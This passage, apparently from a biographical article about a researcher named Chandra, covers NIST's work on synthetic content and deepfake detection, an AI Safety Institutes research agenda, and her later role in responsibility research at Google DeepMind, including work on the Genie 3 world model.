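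NIST kept a large role in AI policy. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the Action Plan names it in more than 25 of over 90 recommended actions. One of these was to consider turning NIST's existing programme for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline, to help keep fake evidence out of the legal system. This continued some of the work on synthetic content, but with a much narrower purpose. By March 2026, none of the four AI focus areas that NIST listed for its Information Technology Laboratory mentioned synthetic content, though one of them, measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy, could include it.

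In July 2025, Australia and Canada led work on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*. Its priorities were building safeguards into models, improving ways to show that content is AI-generated, and studying the effects of such content as it spreads online. The NIST report had identified gaps in all three areas.

### Google DeepMind

Chandra's latest known employer is Google DeepMind, where she heads responsibility research for frontier multimodal models. These are advanced models that handle several kinds of material, such as text, images and video. According to her festival biography, she also works on world models, such as Genie 3, which simulate environments.

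Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic scene that a user can explore for a few minutes, changing the weather or adding objects and characters along the way. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* thanks Chandra by name but does not describe her contribution. The company announced the model in August 2025, so she had probably joined by then, less than nine months after NIST published her report.
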